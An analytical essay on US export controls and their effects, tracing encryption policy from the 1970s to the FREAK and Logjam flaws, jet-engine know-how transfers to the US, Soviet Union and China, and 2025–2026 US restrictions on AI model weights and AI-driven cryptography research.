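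*Scientific Communication and National Security*, a 1982 National Academies panel report, found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but little of it through universities and open research. It recommended leaving most research unrestricted. The panel supported limits short of classification only for a narrow grey area of technologies that were developing fast, had direct military uses, would soon give the Soviets a significant advantage, and were not available from other countries with looser controls. It recommended considering voluntary review in fields other than cryptography only where conditions were suitable. Wallerstein, a consultant to the panel, explains that cryptography was unusual because it had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and the agency reviewing their papers was expert in the subject. Few of the papers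 caused the agency concern. A government office reviewing all of microelectronics would have had none of these advantages.

President Reagan adopted much of this view in National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Under the directive, the results of fundamental research, defined as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If security required control of federally funded research of this kind at universities and laboratories, the government had to classify it. Agencies were to decide whether to classify research before awarding a grant, and to review their grants periodically. They could not restrict unclassified results "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

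This made it harder for an official to pressure a grant holder informally. An agency that wanted to keep results secret had to use a formal procedure, and a university could then refuse the grant. But the directive made a large exception for statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. Export control law was a statute, so the rules Meyer had cited in 1977 survived. The directive also did not cover research that companies funded themselves. It has nevertheless lasted, and the Defense Department has since reaffirmed it, according to AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

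### Forty bits

By the mid-1980s academics could publish much as they liked, but companies could not freely sell encryption abroad. The market was small at first. Pierce puts American exports of encryption devices at $800,000 in 1978 and $1.8 million in 1979. The market grew with personal computers, and by the early 1990s software companies wanted to sell one product worldwide. In 1992 an industry association agreed with the government on quick export approval for programs that used certain ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits.

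Each bit of a key is a zero or a one, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker who knows the cipher can try them all. The times in the table are for a machine that tests a billion keys a second. On average, it would find the right key in half the time shown.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | About 18 minutes |
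| 56 bits | 2^56, about 72,000 trillion | About 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^22 years |

A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key, and a 128-bit key takes about 3 × 10^26 times as long. The Data Encryption Standard, the government's own cipher for unclassified data, used 56 bits. Corrigan-Gibbs reports from declassified documents that the NSA wanted 48 bits and IBM wanted 64, and that they compromised on 56. Inman later said the aim had been to protect people and companies from everyone except a country that made a dedicated effort to break the code. The 40-bit limit protected them from far fewer attackers. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a computer scientist in France, took eight days to find the 40-bit key of a message from Netscape's web browser, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In 1998 the Electronic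 Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000 to build.

Netscape made two versions of its browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. Americans had to confirm that they were entitled to the 128-bit version before they could download it. Many did not bother and used the 40-bit version, so the export rules also weakened encryption within the United States.

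### PGP and the Clipper chip

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption for their email. Friends posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 federal prosecutors began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why, so no court decided whether putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it.

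The investigation did little to contain PGP. Programmers in the Netherlands and New Zealand helped write the second version and released it from outside the United States in 1992. The export rules also treated printed code differently from code on disk. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. When a new version came out in 1997, its makers sent printed copies of the code to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

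The Clinton administration offered a different solution in April 1993. The Clipper chip would encrypt telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher and an 80-bit key, which made it about a trillion times harder to break than 40-bit software. In return, the government would keep a way in:

1. The maker gave each chip its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of it.
2. The caller's chip sent an extra block of data with each call. The block identified the chip and contained the key for that call, locked with the chip's permanent key.
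3. The receiving chip checked the block and refused to work if it was not valid.
4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves of the permanent key, unlock the key for the call, and listen.

Civil liberties groups objected to the government holding everyone's keys. Most academic cryptographers thought a central store of keys would attract thieves, and they distrusted a cipher they could not inspect. Foley says industry leaders backed the chip because it would have let them export strong encryption, while Castro says technology companies opposed it. Both are partly right, since AT&T agreed to put the chip in its telephones and many software companies fought the plan.

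In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the third step. The check depended on a 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore generate random blocks until the chip accepted one, which took an average of 42 minutes on the device Blaze tested. The false block contained nothing the police could use, while the two users still had strong encryption. The delay made the method impractical for phone calls but not for sending files.

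Blaze's method defeated police access, which was the reason the government had wanted the Clipper chip. Castro writes that Blaze showed how the government's safeguards could themselves create security weaknesses, but the method did not let outsiders listen in. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government gave up on the chip.

### From munition to ordinary export

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls on dual-use goods, though companies still needed licences to export strong encryption. For two years they could export 56-bit products, but only if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. In *1997 Congressional Hearings* (1997), a witness from the telephone technology company Qualcomm said that one of its applications had waited 42 days at the State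 Department when the new rules came in. The department returned it without a decision, and the company waited another 42 days for approval from Commerce.

The larger change, in January 2000, allowed companies to export encryption with keys of any length to private users after a single technical review. The exceptions were seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Programmers could publish source code on the internet if they sent the government a copy or the web address. Companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and lawsuits over the rules were still in progress.

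### What the courts decided

Three lawsuits tested whether the government could require a licence to share encryption code. The EFF, which backed one of them, argued in Steele (1995) that the rules were a prior restraint with standards too vague to prevent arbitrary decisions. Pierce had made a similar argument in 1984, pointing out that the rules did not guarantee that a judge would review a refusal.

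Philip Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, set out to show that the export rules were absurd. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which included printed source code for several ciphers, and the department said he could. When he asked about a disk containing the same code, it told him the disk was a munition. The distinction had a practical basis, since a reader would have to type in or scan the printed code before using it, but this would delay a competent foreign programmer very little. Karn sued and lost in 1996. The judge held that the law did not let courts review what the government put on the munitions list. He assumed the code was speech but found the restriction lawful because the government was regulating what the code could do, not the ideas in it. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the Commerce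 Department had taken over the rules, and no court gave Karn a final ruling in his favour.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. A federal trial judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, and she ruled the same way on the Commerce Department's rules in 1997. In May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with her by two votes to one, but said it was not ruling that all software was speech.

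The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion less than five months later, in September 1999, when it agreed to the government's request for a rehearing before a larger group of its judges. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the court returned the case to the trial judge. She dismissed what remained of it in 2003 because the government was not threatening to prosecute Bernstein. Mark and Scher are right that *Bernstein* is not binding, but they mistakenly attribute this to the government withdrawing the case rather than to the court withdrawing its opinion.

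Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. He challenged the export rules and lost in the trial court in 1998. In April 2000 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This ruling binds federal trial courts in the four states the circuit covers. But the judges did not strike down the export rules. They said that code's practical function also mattered, and that the government could restrict code if it had a substantial enough interest. They sent the case back so that the trial court could consider the new, looser rules.

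None of these cases produced a lasting appeals court ruling that the controls were unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court never considered the question, although popular accounts often say that the cases established a right to publish code and ended the controls. The lawsuits may have influenced the government, which changed its rules while it faced a possible defeat in the Ninth Circuit. The software industry was pressing for the same change, so the government's reasons are hard to separate.

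### Weak keys that outlived the rules

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on a type of encryption. In the 1990s designers built weak "export-grade" options into this procedure so that American products could work legally with foreign ones. These used 40-bit keys for messages and 512-bit RSA keys to set up the connection. An attacker breaks an RSA key by factoring a number, which is much faster than trying every key, so even 512 bits is weak. Many programmers left the options in place after 2000. In March 2015 researchers in France and at Microsoft revealed an attack called FREAK that used them:

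1. An attacker who controls part of the network alters the browser's first message so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
2. A server that still supports this sends a 512-bit key.
3. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the weak key although it did not ask for one.
4. The attacker factors the key and can then read or change what passes between them.

Factoring one key took about seven hours and roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker could reuse the result. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

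In May another group revealed Logjam, which attacked export-grade versions of the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. The flaw was in the design of the connection procedure, so it affected even browsers without the programming error. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. After a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

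| Share of secure web servers open to attack when the flaw became public | FREAK | Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Among the million most popular sites | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Among all sites with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |

The research teams got these figures by scanning the internet for servers that accepted weak keys. Nobody knows how many break-ins there were. Programmers share the blame because they kept the obsolete options for fifteen years, but those options existed only because of the export rules, and they endangered Americans as much as foreigners.

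### Did the controls fail, or did they buy time?

One explanation for the controls' failure is that governments cannot keep mathematics from crossing borders. Foley notes that foreign companies could build their own versions of American ciphers because the designs were public. In 1995 Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, began releasing a free library of full-strength web encryption, which later became the basis of OpenSSL, one of the most widely used encryption programs. A foreign government or a careful criminal could have had strong encryption throughout the 1990s, and the people with weak encryption were mostly ordinary users who took whatever came with their software.

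The opposite view is that the policy may have worked, if its aim was to delay the spread of strong encryption to those ordinary users. An agency that listens to a large part of the world's communications benefits if most people use weak encryption by default, even if a few experts do better. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that people had adopted the new cryptography much more slowly than he had expected. Less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had forecast, and the harm to its work was smaller than he had feared.

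Inman, however, explained the slow adoption of encryption by saying "there was no demand" outside governments, and Hellman added that people who did use it often made mistakes. Slow adoption is therefore poor evidence that the controls held encryption back, at least in the 1980s. The evidence is better for the second half of the 1990s, when Netscape had a browser with strong encryption but the law barred it from shipping that version to most of its customers abroad. For web browsers, this delay lasted about five years. The controls explain much less of what happened after 2000. Firefox did not load more than half of its pages over encrypted connections until early 2017, seventeen years after websites became free to use strong encryption.

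Outsiders also cannot tell what the NSA learned from the messages it could still read, so they cannot weigh that benefit against the lost sales and the weak keys. Inman came to doubt his earlier priorities. After thieves stole parts of the F-35 fighter jet's design, he worried about poorly protected private computers as much as Hellman had in the 1970s. Asked in 2014 whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's.

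## Jet engines: the control of know-how

Encryption was hard to control because a programmer who reads a description of a cipher can write a version that works as well as the original. Jet engines are harder to copy from a description. Their principle has been public since the early 1930s, but only a handful of countries can develop and build good military ones, according to *Powering Proliferation*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies report by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues.

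Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, applied for a British patent on a jet engine in January 1930. The Air Ministry saw no use for it and did not ask for secrecy, so anyone could read the published design. Whittle let the patent lapse in 1935 because he could not afford the £5 renewal fee. In Germany, the physicist Hans von Ohain, who said he had thought of the jet engine independently, designed one that flew in August 1939. Whittle's engine first flew in May 1941.

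An engine maker needs the right materials as well as a working design. Germany was short of nickel and chromium during the Second World War, so its engineers made many hot parts from ordinary steel with a protective coating. The engines in its first jet fighters often lasted only 10 to 25 hours.

### Inside the hot section

The compressor at the front of a jet engine squeezes the incoming air. Burning fuel in the combustor heats the air, and the hot gas spins a turbine on its way out. The turbine drives the compressor and, in a modern turbofan, a large fan that provides much of the thrust. Engineers call the combustor and turbine the hot section.

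Designers want high pressures because they get more work from the same fuel. In an ideal engine with no losses, the share of the fuel's heat that becomes useful work is

efficiency = 1 − 1 / r^0.286

where r is the number of times by which the compressor multiplies the pressure. Whittle's early engines had a ratio of about 4, which gives 33 percent. A ratio of 40, common in modern airliner engines, gives 65 percent, though real engines fall well short of both figures. Squeezing air that much also heats it to about 550°C before any fuel burns, which is hot enough to melt zinc. This is the air that has to cool the turbine.

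The gas entering the turbine of a modern fighter engine can be about 1,700°C, a few hundred degrees above the melting point of the nickel alloys in the blades. The blades also carry a heavy load. A 300-gram blade circling 40 centimetres from the shaft 10,000 times a minute pulls outwards with a force equal to the weight of about 13 tonnes.

Hot metal under such a load slowly stretches, which engineers call creep. Ordinary cast metal consists of many small crystals, and at high temperatures it tends to creep and crack along the boundaries between them. Manufacturers therefore cast the most heavily stressed blades as single crystals:

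1. Workers make a wax model of the blade around a ceramic core in the shape of the future cooling channels, and build a ceramic mould around the wax.
2. They melt out the wax, stand the mould on a chilled plate in a furnace, and pour in molten alloy.
3. They slowly lower the mould out of the furnace, so that the metal solidifies from the bottom up. Many crystals begin to grow, but a narrow spiral passage lets only one of them reach the blade.
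4. They dissolve the core with chemicals and drill small holes from the surface into the channels.
5. They coat the blade with a metal layer that resists oxidation, and often with a thin layer of insulating ceramic.

Cooler air from the compressor flows through the channels and out of the holes, then spreads over the blade in a protective film. If the ceramic coating flakes off or dust blocks the holes, the metal can overheat and fail.

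Textbooks describe all these steps, but a foundry learns from practice how fast to lower a mould of a particular shape, what makes a second crystal form, and how large a flaw an inspector can safely accept. A rival can cut up a finished blade to learn its shape and composition, but will find it much harder to learn how the maker cast it and how many attempts failed first.

Testing also takes years. Creep and fatigue may appear only after thousands of hours, and running an engine continuously for 10,000 hours takes almost fourteen months. Engineers can shorten a test by using harsher conditions, but they need to know which ones cause the same failures as normal flying. They learn this largely from worn parts and failure reports, which established companies have collected for decades.

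### Engines that Britain gave, sold and licensed

Britain passed jet engines to three other countries, each of which then tried to make its own.

In April 1941 General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army's air forces, visited Britain, saw how far Whittle had got, and asked for the engine. On 1 October an American bomber secretly carried one to the United States, along with drawings of a newer model and a few people from Whittle's company. The engine went to General Electric (GE), which already made turbines driven by the exhaust of piston engines. GE had its own version running by April 1942, and two of these engines powered the first American jet that October. Holderness and colleagues say Britain transferred the technology to the United States after the war, but they overlook this shipment.

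In 1946 the British government approved the sale of Rolls-Royce Nene engines to the Soviet Union. The Nene was one of the most powerful jet engines in the world, but it was no longer secret, and Britain wanted the export income. The first MiG-15 fighter flew with an imported Nene in December 1947. Soviet factories were producing a copy, the RD-45, within about two years of the first deliveries, and an improved version powered later MiG-15s, which fought American pilots in Korea. Soviet metallurgists had to work out the blade alloy, but the blades had no cooling channels, which made them easier to copy. Soviet engineers had also practised on captured German engines. With Soviet help, China was making a descendant of the Nene by 1956.

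In December 1975 Rolls-Royce agreed to license the Spey, a military turbofan from the 1960s, to China. Holderness and colleagues, who date the sale to 1976, report that it included the machinery to make the engine. They say China was expected to start production in about 10 years but took 30, and that the factory did not produce homegrown engines until 2013. Chinese accounts usually date the approval of an all-Chinese version to 2003.

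| Recipient | What it received | When | First result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | An engine, drawings and a few experts | October 1941 | American version flies, October 1942 | 1 year |
| Soviet Union | Nene engines | From 1946–47 | Copy in production, 1948–49 | About 2 years |
| China | Spey licence, machinery and training | December 1975 | All-Chinese version, 2003 or 2013 | 28 to 38 years |

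China had the most formal help of the three and was by far the slowest. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) describes the acquisition as "painstaking and at times baffling". It uses the term absorptive capacity for a country's ability to recognize, take in and use outside knowledge. GE had this capacity in 1941 because it made similar turbines. China in 1975 was near the end of the Cultural Revolution, which had badly disrupted its universities and factories. The Spey was also much more complicated than the Nene.

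China also had less reason to hurry than the table suggests. Its engineers had assembled some Speys by about 1980, but the aircraft they were meant for did not fly until 1988, so the factory had few orders. Britain interpreted the 1989 European arms embargo on China narrowly and kept exporting Spey engines for a time, so China did not depend entirely on its own production.

### What Washington licenses

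The United States controls the know-how for making the hot section of civil jet engines more tightly than most civil technology. BIS's *§ 742.14 Significant items* (2024) requires a licence to send technology for developing, producing or overhauling hot-section parts to any country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Even France and Japan are covered. Officials judge each application on the country, the final user, the technology, its purpose and any assurances against diversion. The State Department controls military engine technology under its separate rules for arms.

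The Commerce Department's *Significant Items; Hot Section Technology* (2002) and BIS's *Significant Items* (2007) each give a licence total for a different year. Most of the licences were for hot-section technology.

| Fiscal year | Licences approved | Total value | Applications not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 130 | $31.0 million | 2 returned without action |
| 2006 | 153 | $14.6 million | No rejections for hot-section technology |

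Of the 2006 licences, 46 were for deemed exports to foreign nationals in the United States. In both years only Canada was exempt from the rule, so many of the licences may have been for work with close allies, but the totals are not broken down by country.

The rule may have stopped some transfers even though no applications were rejected. A company that expects a refusal has little reason to apply, and officials can attach conditions to the licences they grant. The Commerce Department judged in 2007 that the control was likely to achieve its purpose, but it was assessing its own policy. It also acknowledged that other countries made hot sections.

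An earlier dispute shows how a licence can protect the most sensitive part of an engine without stopping trade. In the early 1970s GE and the French company SNECMA, now Safran, wanted to build an airliner engine around the core of an American bomber engine. The Nixon administration refused a licence in 1972. The next year it accepted an arrangement in which GE built the core, including the hottest parts, and shipped it complete to France. SNECMA worked on the fan and other cooler parts. Their joint company, CFM, became one of the world's largest makers of airliner engines.

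### COCOM and the propeller machines

COCOM, the Western committee on exports to the communist bloc, included most NATO members and Japan. It met regularly in Paris and remained an informal "gentlemen's agreement", according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*. Britain sold China the Spey jet engine without asking COCOM for approval, and the American government quietly let the sale go ahead.

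J. Fred Bucy's Pentagon task force wanted controls to concentrate on know-how. "Technology is not science and it is not products," it wrote in its 1976 report. The Defense Department then drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. The list widened the controls because civilian and military products often depend on the same know-how. The task force even argued that ordinary commercial computers should be controlled, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology.

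The best-known breach of COCOM's controls involved machine tools. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms company, supplied the controls. The sales became a scandal in 1987, and American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter. The machines may have contributed, but Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived, and John Walker, an American spy, had already helped the Soviets learn how well the US Navy could track their submarines.

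James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the United States responded by tightening its controls on machine tools, and that this drove American toolmakers out of business and left the country dependent on foreign suppliers. But Japanese competitors had already been taking the toolmakers' customers, so the controls were probably only part of the cause.

Estimates of what COCOM achieved are rough. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that export controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years, though he ran the export controls himself. The article also cites Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases and thefts of technology and concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. According to Cheung and colleagues, the CIA estimated in 1985 that stolen Western technology could shorten a Soviet weapons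 project by up to two years if it was well advanced, and by as much as five if it was at an early stage. *Hard Then, Harder Now* puts more weight on the Soviet economy, which was bad at using the technology it obtained.

COCOM closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members and a common control list that includes most hot-section technology. The arrangement names no target countries, and each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale. Russia has used its membership to obstruct updates to the list, and China does not belong. Western governments that want to restrict sales to either country therefore have to coordinate in smaller groups.

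### Does complexity protect the leader?

China did not master the Spey soon after Britain licensed it, so rules alone cannot be what keeps engine technology from spreading. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that weapons have become so complex that copying the leader's research no longer saves a latecomer time or money. They disagree with the many scholars who assume that a latecomer can catch up cheaply this way.

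Complexity makes copying harder partly because parts affect one another. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. An accurately copied turbine blade may still crack because air from a slightly different compressor cools it unevenly. The copier then has to understand the whole engine, which takes much of the research that copying was supposed to avoid.

*Why China has not Caught up yet* compares two rivalries. Between 1890 and 1915 Germany competed with Britain at sea and built a battleship comparable to the British *Dreadnought* of 1906. China has had much more trouble imitating American stealth fighters, even though it could use cyber espionage and buy components on a global market. Gilli and Gilli conclude that the growing complexity of weapons has offset the help imitators get from globalization and better communications.

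These two cases differ in more than complexity. Germany already had excellent steelmakers and shipyards, and governments before 1914 placed few limits on selling arms technology. China started with much weaker industry and has faced Western arms embargoes since 1989. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of China's delay was due to the complexity of the aircraft and how much to the embargoes.

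Cheung and colleagues reach a different conclusion about imitation. They think foreign technology, together with China's growing ability to absorb it, did more than anything else to revive the Chinese defence industry. *Hard Then, Harder Now* raises the military objection that a rival's equipment can be good enough to make it dangerous without ever matching the best. Gilli and Gilli also don't say by when a determined imitator should have succeeded, so their argument fits a ten-year delay as well as a forty-year one.

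### China's engines in late 2026

China's record since 2018 supports Gilli and Gilli's view of how long the most advanced engines take to develop, but not their view of whether copying helps. The WS-10 fighter engine grew out of China's reverse engineering of Russian Su-27 technology, according to Holderness and colleagues. Russia had licensed China to build the Su-27 and sent assembly lines and advisers. An improved WS-10 has replaced Russian engines as the main engine of China's J-20 stealth fighter. China therefore obtained a useful engine by copying, though with years of Russian help.

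The more powerful WS-15 has taken much longer. China began developing it in the late 1990s, and it first flew on a J-20 in 2022. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that two J-20As, the newest version of the fighter, appeared with WS-10 engines in a rehearsal for the Zhuhai airshow on 4 December 2026. Newdick says it is unclear how many aircraft have the WS-15. The engine may still have problems, or the air force may consider the latest WS-10 good enough.

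Four days later, Chinese state media presented a new military engine called Tianshan. The manufacturer said it had single-crystal turbine blades, and state television said it was already in advanced fighters (Liang, 2026, *China's new-generation high-thrust Tianshan turbofan engine reaches internationally advanced standards*). Officials had not confirmed which fighter used it, and Liang does not connect it with the WS-15. If the state media are right, China has put at least one engine with this kind of blade into service.

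A long development period alone does not show that a country is bad at making engines. The American engine for the F-22, to which analysts often compare the J-20, took 22 years to go from the first development contracts in 1983 to service in 2005. The WS-15, China's engine for the J-20, is about two decades behind the American engine, but its development has taken only some years longer.

China is developing a civil engine, the CJ-1000A, for the C919 airliner, which now flies with CFM's LEAP engines. The CJ-1000A has completed most of its safety tests, and industry sources expect Chinese regulators to certify it in 2027 or 2028, according to 于 (2026), in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*. The tests include exposure to ice, large amounts of water and bird strikes. After certification, the engine must still be flight-tested on the C919, and regulators must check the modified aircraft because a new engine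 changes its loads and controls. The developers want the engine to burn 7 percent less fuel than the LEAP.

In 2009, China set up the company that makes the CJ-1000A, so certification would come 18 or 19 years later. CFM launched the LEAP in 2008 and had the C919's version certified in 2016. CFM's parent companies had already worked together for more than thirty years and could draw on their experience with thousands of earlier engines.

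### Espionage and bargaining

Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, tried to get some of that experience from employees of Western aerospace companies. He asked them to share manufacturing data and to talk to Chinese engineers. In 2017 a GE engineer gave a paid talk at a university in Nanjing, and Xu later asked him for details of how GE designed its composite fan blades. By then the FBI and GE were watching. They lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in April 2018. An American jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The United States released him in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

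Xu's interest in live talks suggests that China needed explanations as well as documents. Holderness and colleagues say that Chinese companies had been unable to use stolen information successfully. They quote David Markov of the Institute for Defense Analyses, who blames the lack of apprenticeships and long specialized experience. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because a Chinese company would be unlikely to say so if stolen data had spared it two years of failed tests.

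The US government has also withheld finished engines to pressure China. In May 2025 the Trump administration suspended some sales of jet engine technology in response to China's limits on exports of critical minerals, according to AIAA's *U.S. Suspends Exports of Jet Engine and Semiconductor Technology to China* (2025), which quotes the *New York Times*. The suspension covered the LEAP engines for COMAC, the state-owned maker of the C919. The administration allowed exports again in early July.

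A government can bargain with engine deliveries because it can stop them one month and resume them the next, which it cannot do with know-how that a rival has already learned. The government's willingness to lift the suspension in a trade dispute suggests that the main purpose was bargaining rather than keeping COMAC from learning how the engines worked. COMAC had also been receiving LEAP engines for years before the suspension.

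The pressure has since returned in a milder form. In October 2026 the Commerce Department was limiting how many aircraft parts it licensed for COMAC, according to ch-aviation's *US caps aircraft parts exports to COMAC*. The German trade report *USA begrenzen Lieferungen von Flugzeugteilen an Comac* cites insiders who say that licensing of aviation exports to China has also slowed.

Using engines for bargaining gives China a stronger reason to make its own. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at a China Southern Airlines base, said a Chinese engine mattered far beyond its commercial use. COMAC might accept a less efficient engine if it could be sure of the supply.

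### Rules, difficulty and company secrets

The Spey licence is the best evidence that engine technology is hard to master even when its owner is willing to teach it. Weak demand and China's political turmoil lengthened the delay in producing the engine, but export rules can't explain most of it, because Rolls-Royce had supplied the rights, machinery and training.

Companies would keep secrets even without government rules. GE has commercial reasons to hide how it casts blades, and its division of work with SNECMA protected those secrets from a partner that might become a competitor. But companies sometimes sell what they know, as Rolls-Royce did with the Nene and the Spey. Export controls make the most difference when a company would otherwise sell. Licence statistics miss many of these cases because companies don't apply to make sales they know the government will refuse.

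Lewis considers the restrictions on know-how for military engine parts one of the few successes of American export controls. He is generally critical of those controls, which gives his judgement some weight, but he does not estimate how much time the engine restrictions gained.

The effect of controls may be easier to see in machine tools. Holderness and colleagues say Russia kept much of its engine knowledge after the Soviet collapse but lost production capability, and imported 80 to 90 percent of its machine tools between 2009 and 2019. After Western sanctions in 2014 limited imports of components, Russia's output of machine tools fell from 3,871 in 2014 to 3,367 in 2015. Oil prices also collapsed in those years and Russia went into recession, so sanctions may not explain the whole fall. Some tools still got through, including a German grinding machine imported in 2018 by a Russian engine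 company under American sanctions.

China also imports its most complex machine tools from countries including Germany, Japan and Italy. If those countries jointly refused to sell or service these tools, that could slow Chinese engine makers more than another American rule on documents would, at least until Chinese toolmakers caught up.

Holderness and colleagues also compare aircraft engines with the turbines that power ships, which use similar but simpler technology. They put China's historical lag at about 30 years for aircraft engines and closer to 15 for ship turbines. The difference suggests that complexity matters, but easier access to foreign know-how may also explain some of it, since Ukraine licensed a ship turbine to China in the 1990s.

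## Restrictions on AI models and research in 2025 and 2026

A trained AI model is easier to copy than a turbine blade, which a rival with stolen drawings must still learn to cast. The model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough suitable chips can run it. AI developers also try to protect algorithmic insights, the methods that make models cheaper to train or more capable. An employee can take these to a competitor without copying any files.

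Since 2025 the US government has tried to control who can obtain or use certain AI models. In autumn 2026 it also reportedly asked AI companies to pause some research on using AI to break codes, but not research on building better AI.

### Model weights and foreign users

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule concerned computer chips, but it also required an export licence for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations (a hundred trillion trillion). Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries did not need a licence for most destinations. The rule did not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Requiring a licence for those would have achieved little, since anyone abroad could already download them.

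The threshold was based on the amount of computation used in training, so a developer with better methods could have trained an equally capable model and stayed below it. The rule would therefore have needed regular revision.

The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with the many countries placed in a lower tier. Because the rule was withdrawn so early, it is not known whether it would have kept any model weights from a rival.

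In June 2026 the government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down for all its customers, including Americans, and the government lifted the order around 1 July. People who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so the order controlled the models' use rather than their export in the ordinary sense. It resembled the deemed-export rule for foreigners in American laboratories, except that a company selling a service online may not know its customers' nationality, whereas a laboratory knows who works there.

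The government may also be stopping some models before the public hears of them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article names neither the models nor its sources, and does not explain what would happen to a company that released one of these models anyway. The executive order of June 2026 only encourages developers to give the government early access, so if VandeHei is right, officials have been applying stricter rules in private than they published.

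### The request to stop breaking codes

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models in the preceding months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and fixing a programming mistake will not remove them. The companies said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers and approved by NIST, the US government's standards agency.

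According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and the government's AI testing centre since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause, partly because it feared that China would steal the work, since the companies are responsible for their own security.

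A Reuters report published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), says that all three companies paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google's research nearly stopped in November. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of a *New York Times* article, adds that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

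Reuters also reported that the NSA had shown the companies proposals for longer-lasting rules:

1. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances to do sensitive cryptography work.
2. Companies would limit how far their customers could use AI to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms.
3. The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking.

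Reuters could not establish whether these measures would become formal rules, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. They would go much further than the 1980s review scheme, in which the NSA read cryptographers' papers but authors could ignore its objections. A clearance requirement would let the government decide who could do the research.

On 8 December the NSA responded to the press reports, saying that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" and that it was helping AI companies defend themselves against foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). This is not a clear denial that the agency had asked for a pause, because it could have asked for one in a single field and still believed that it was not slowing technology in general.

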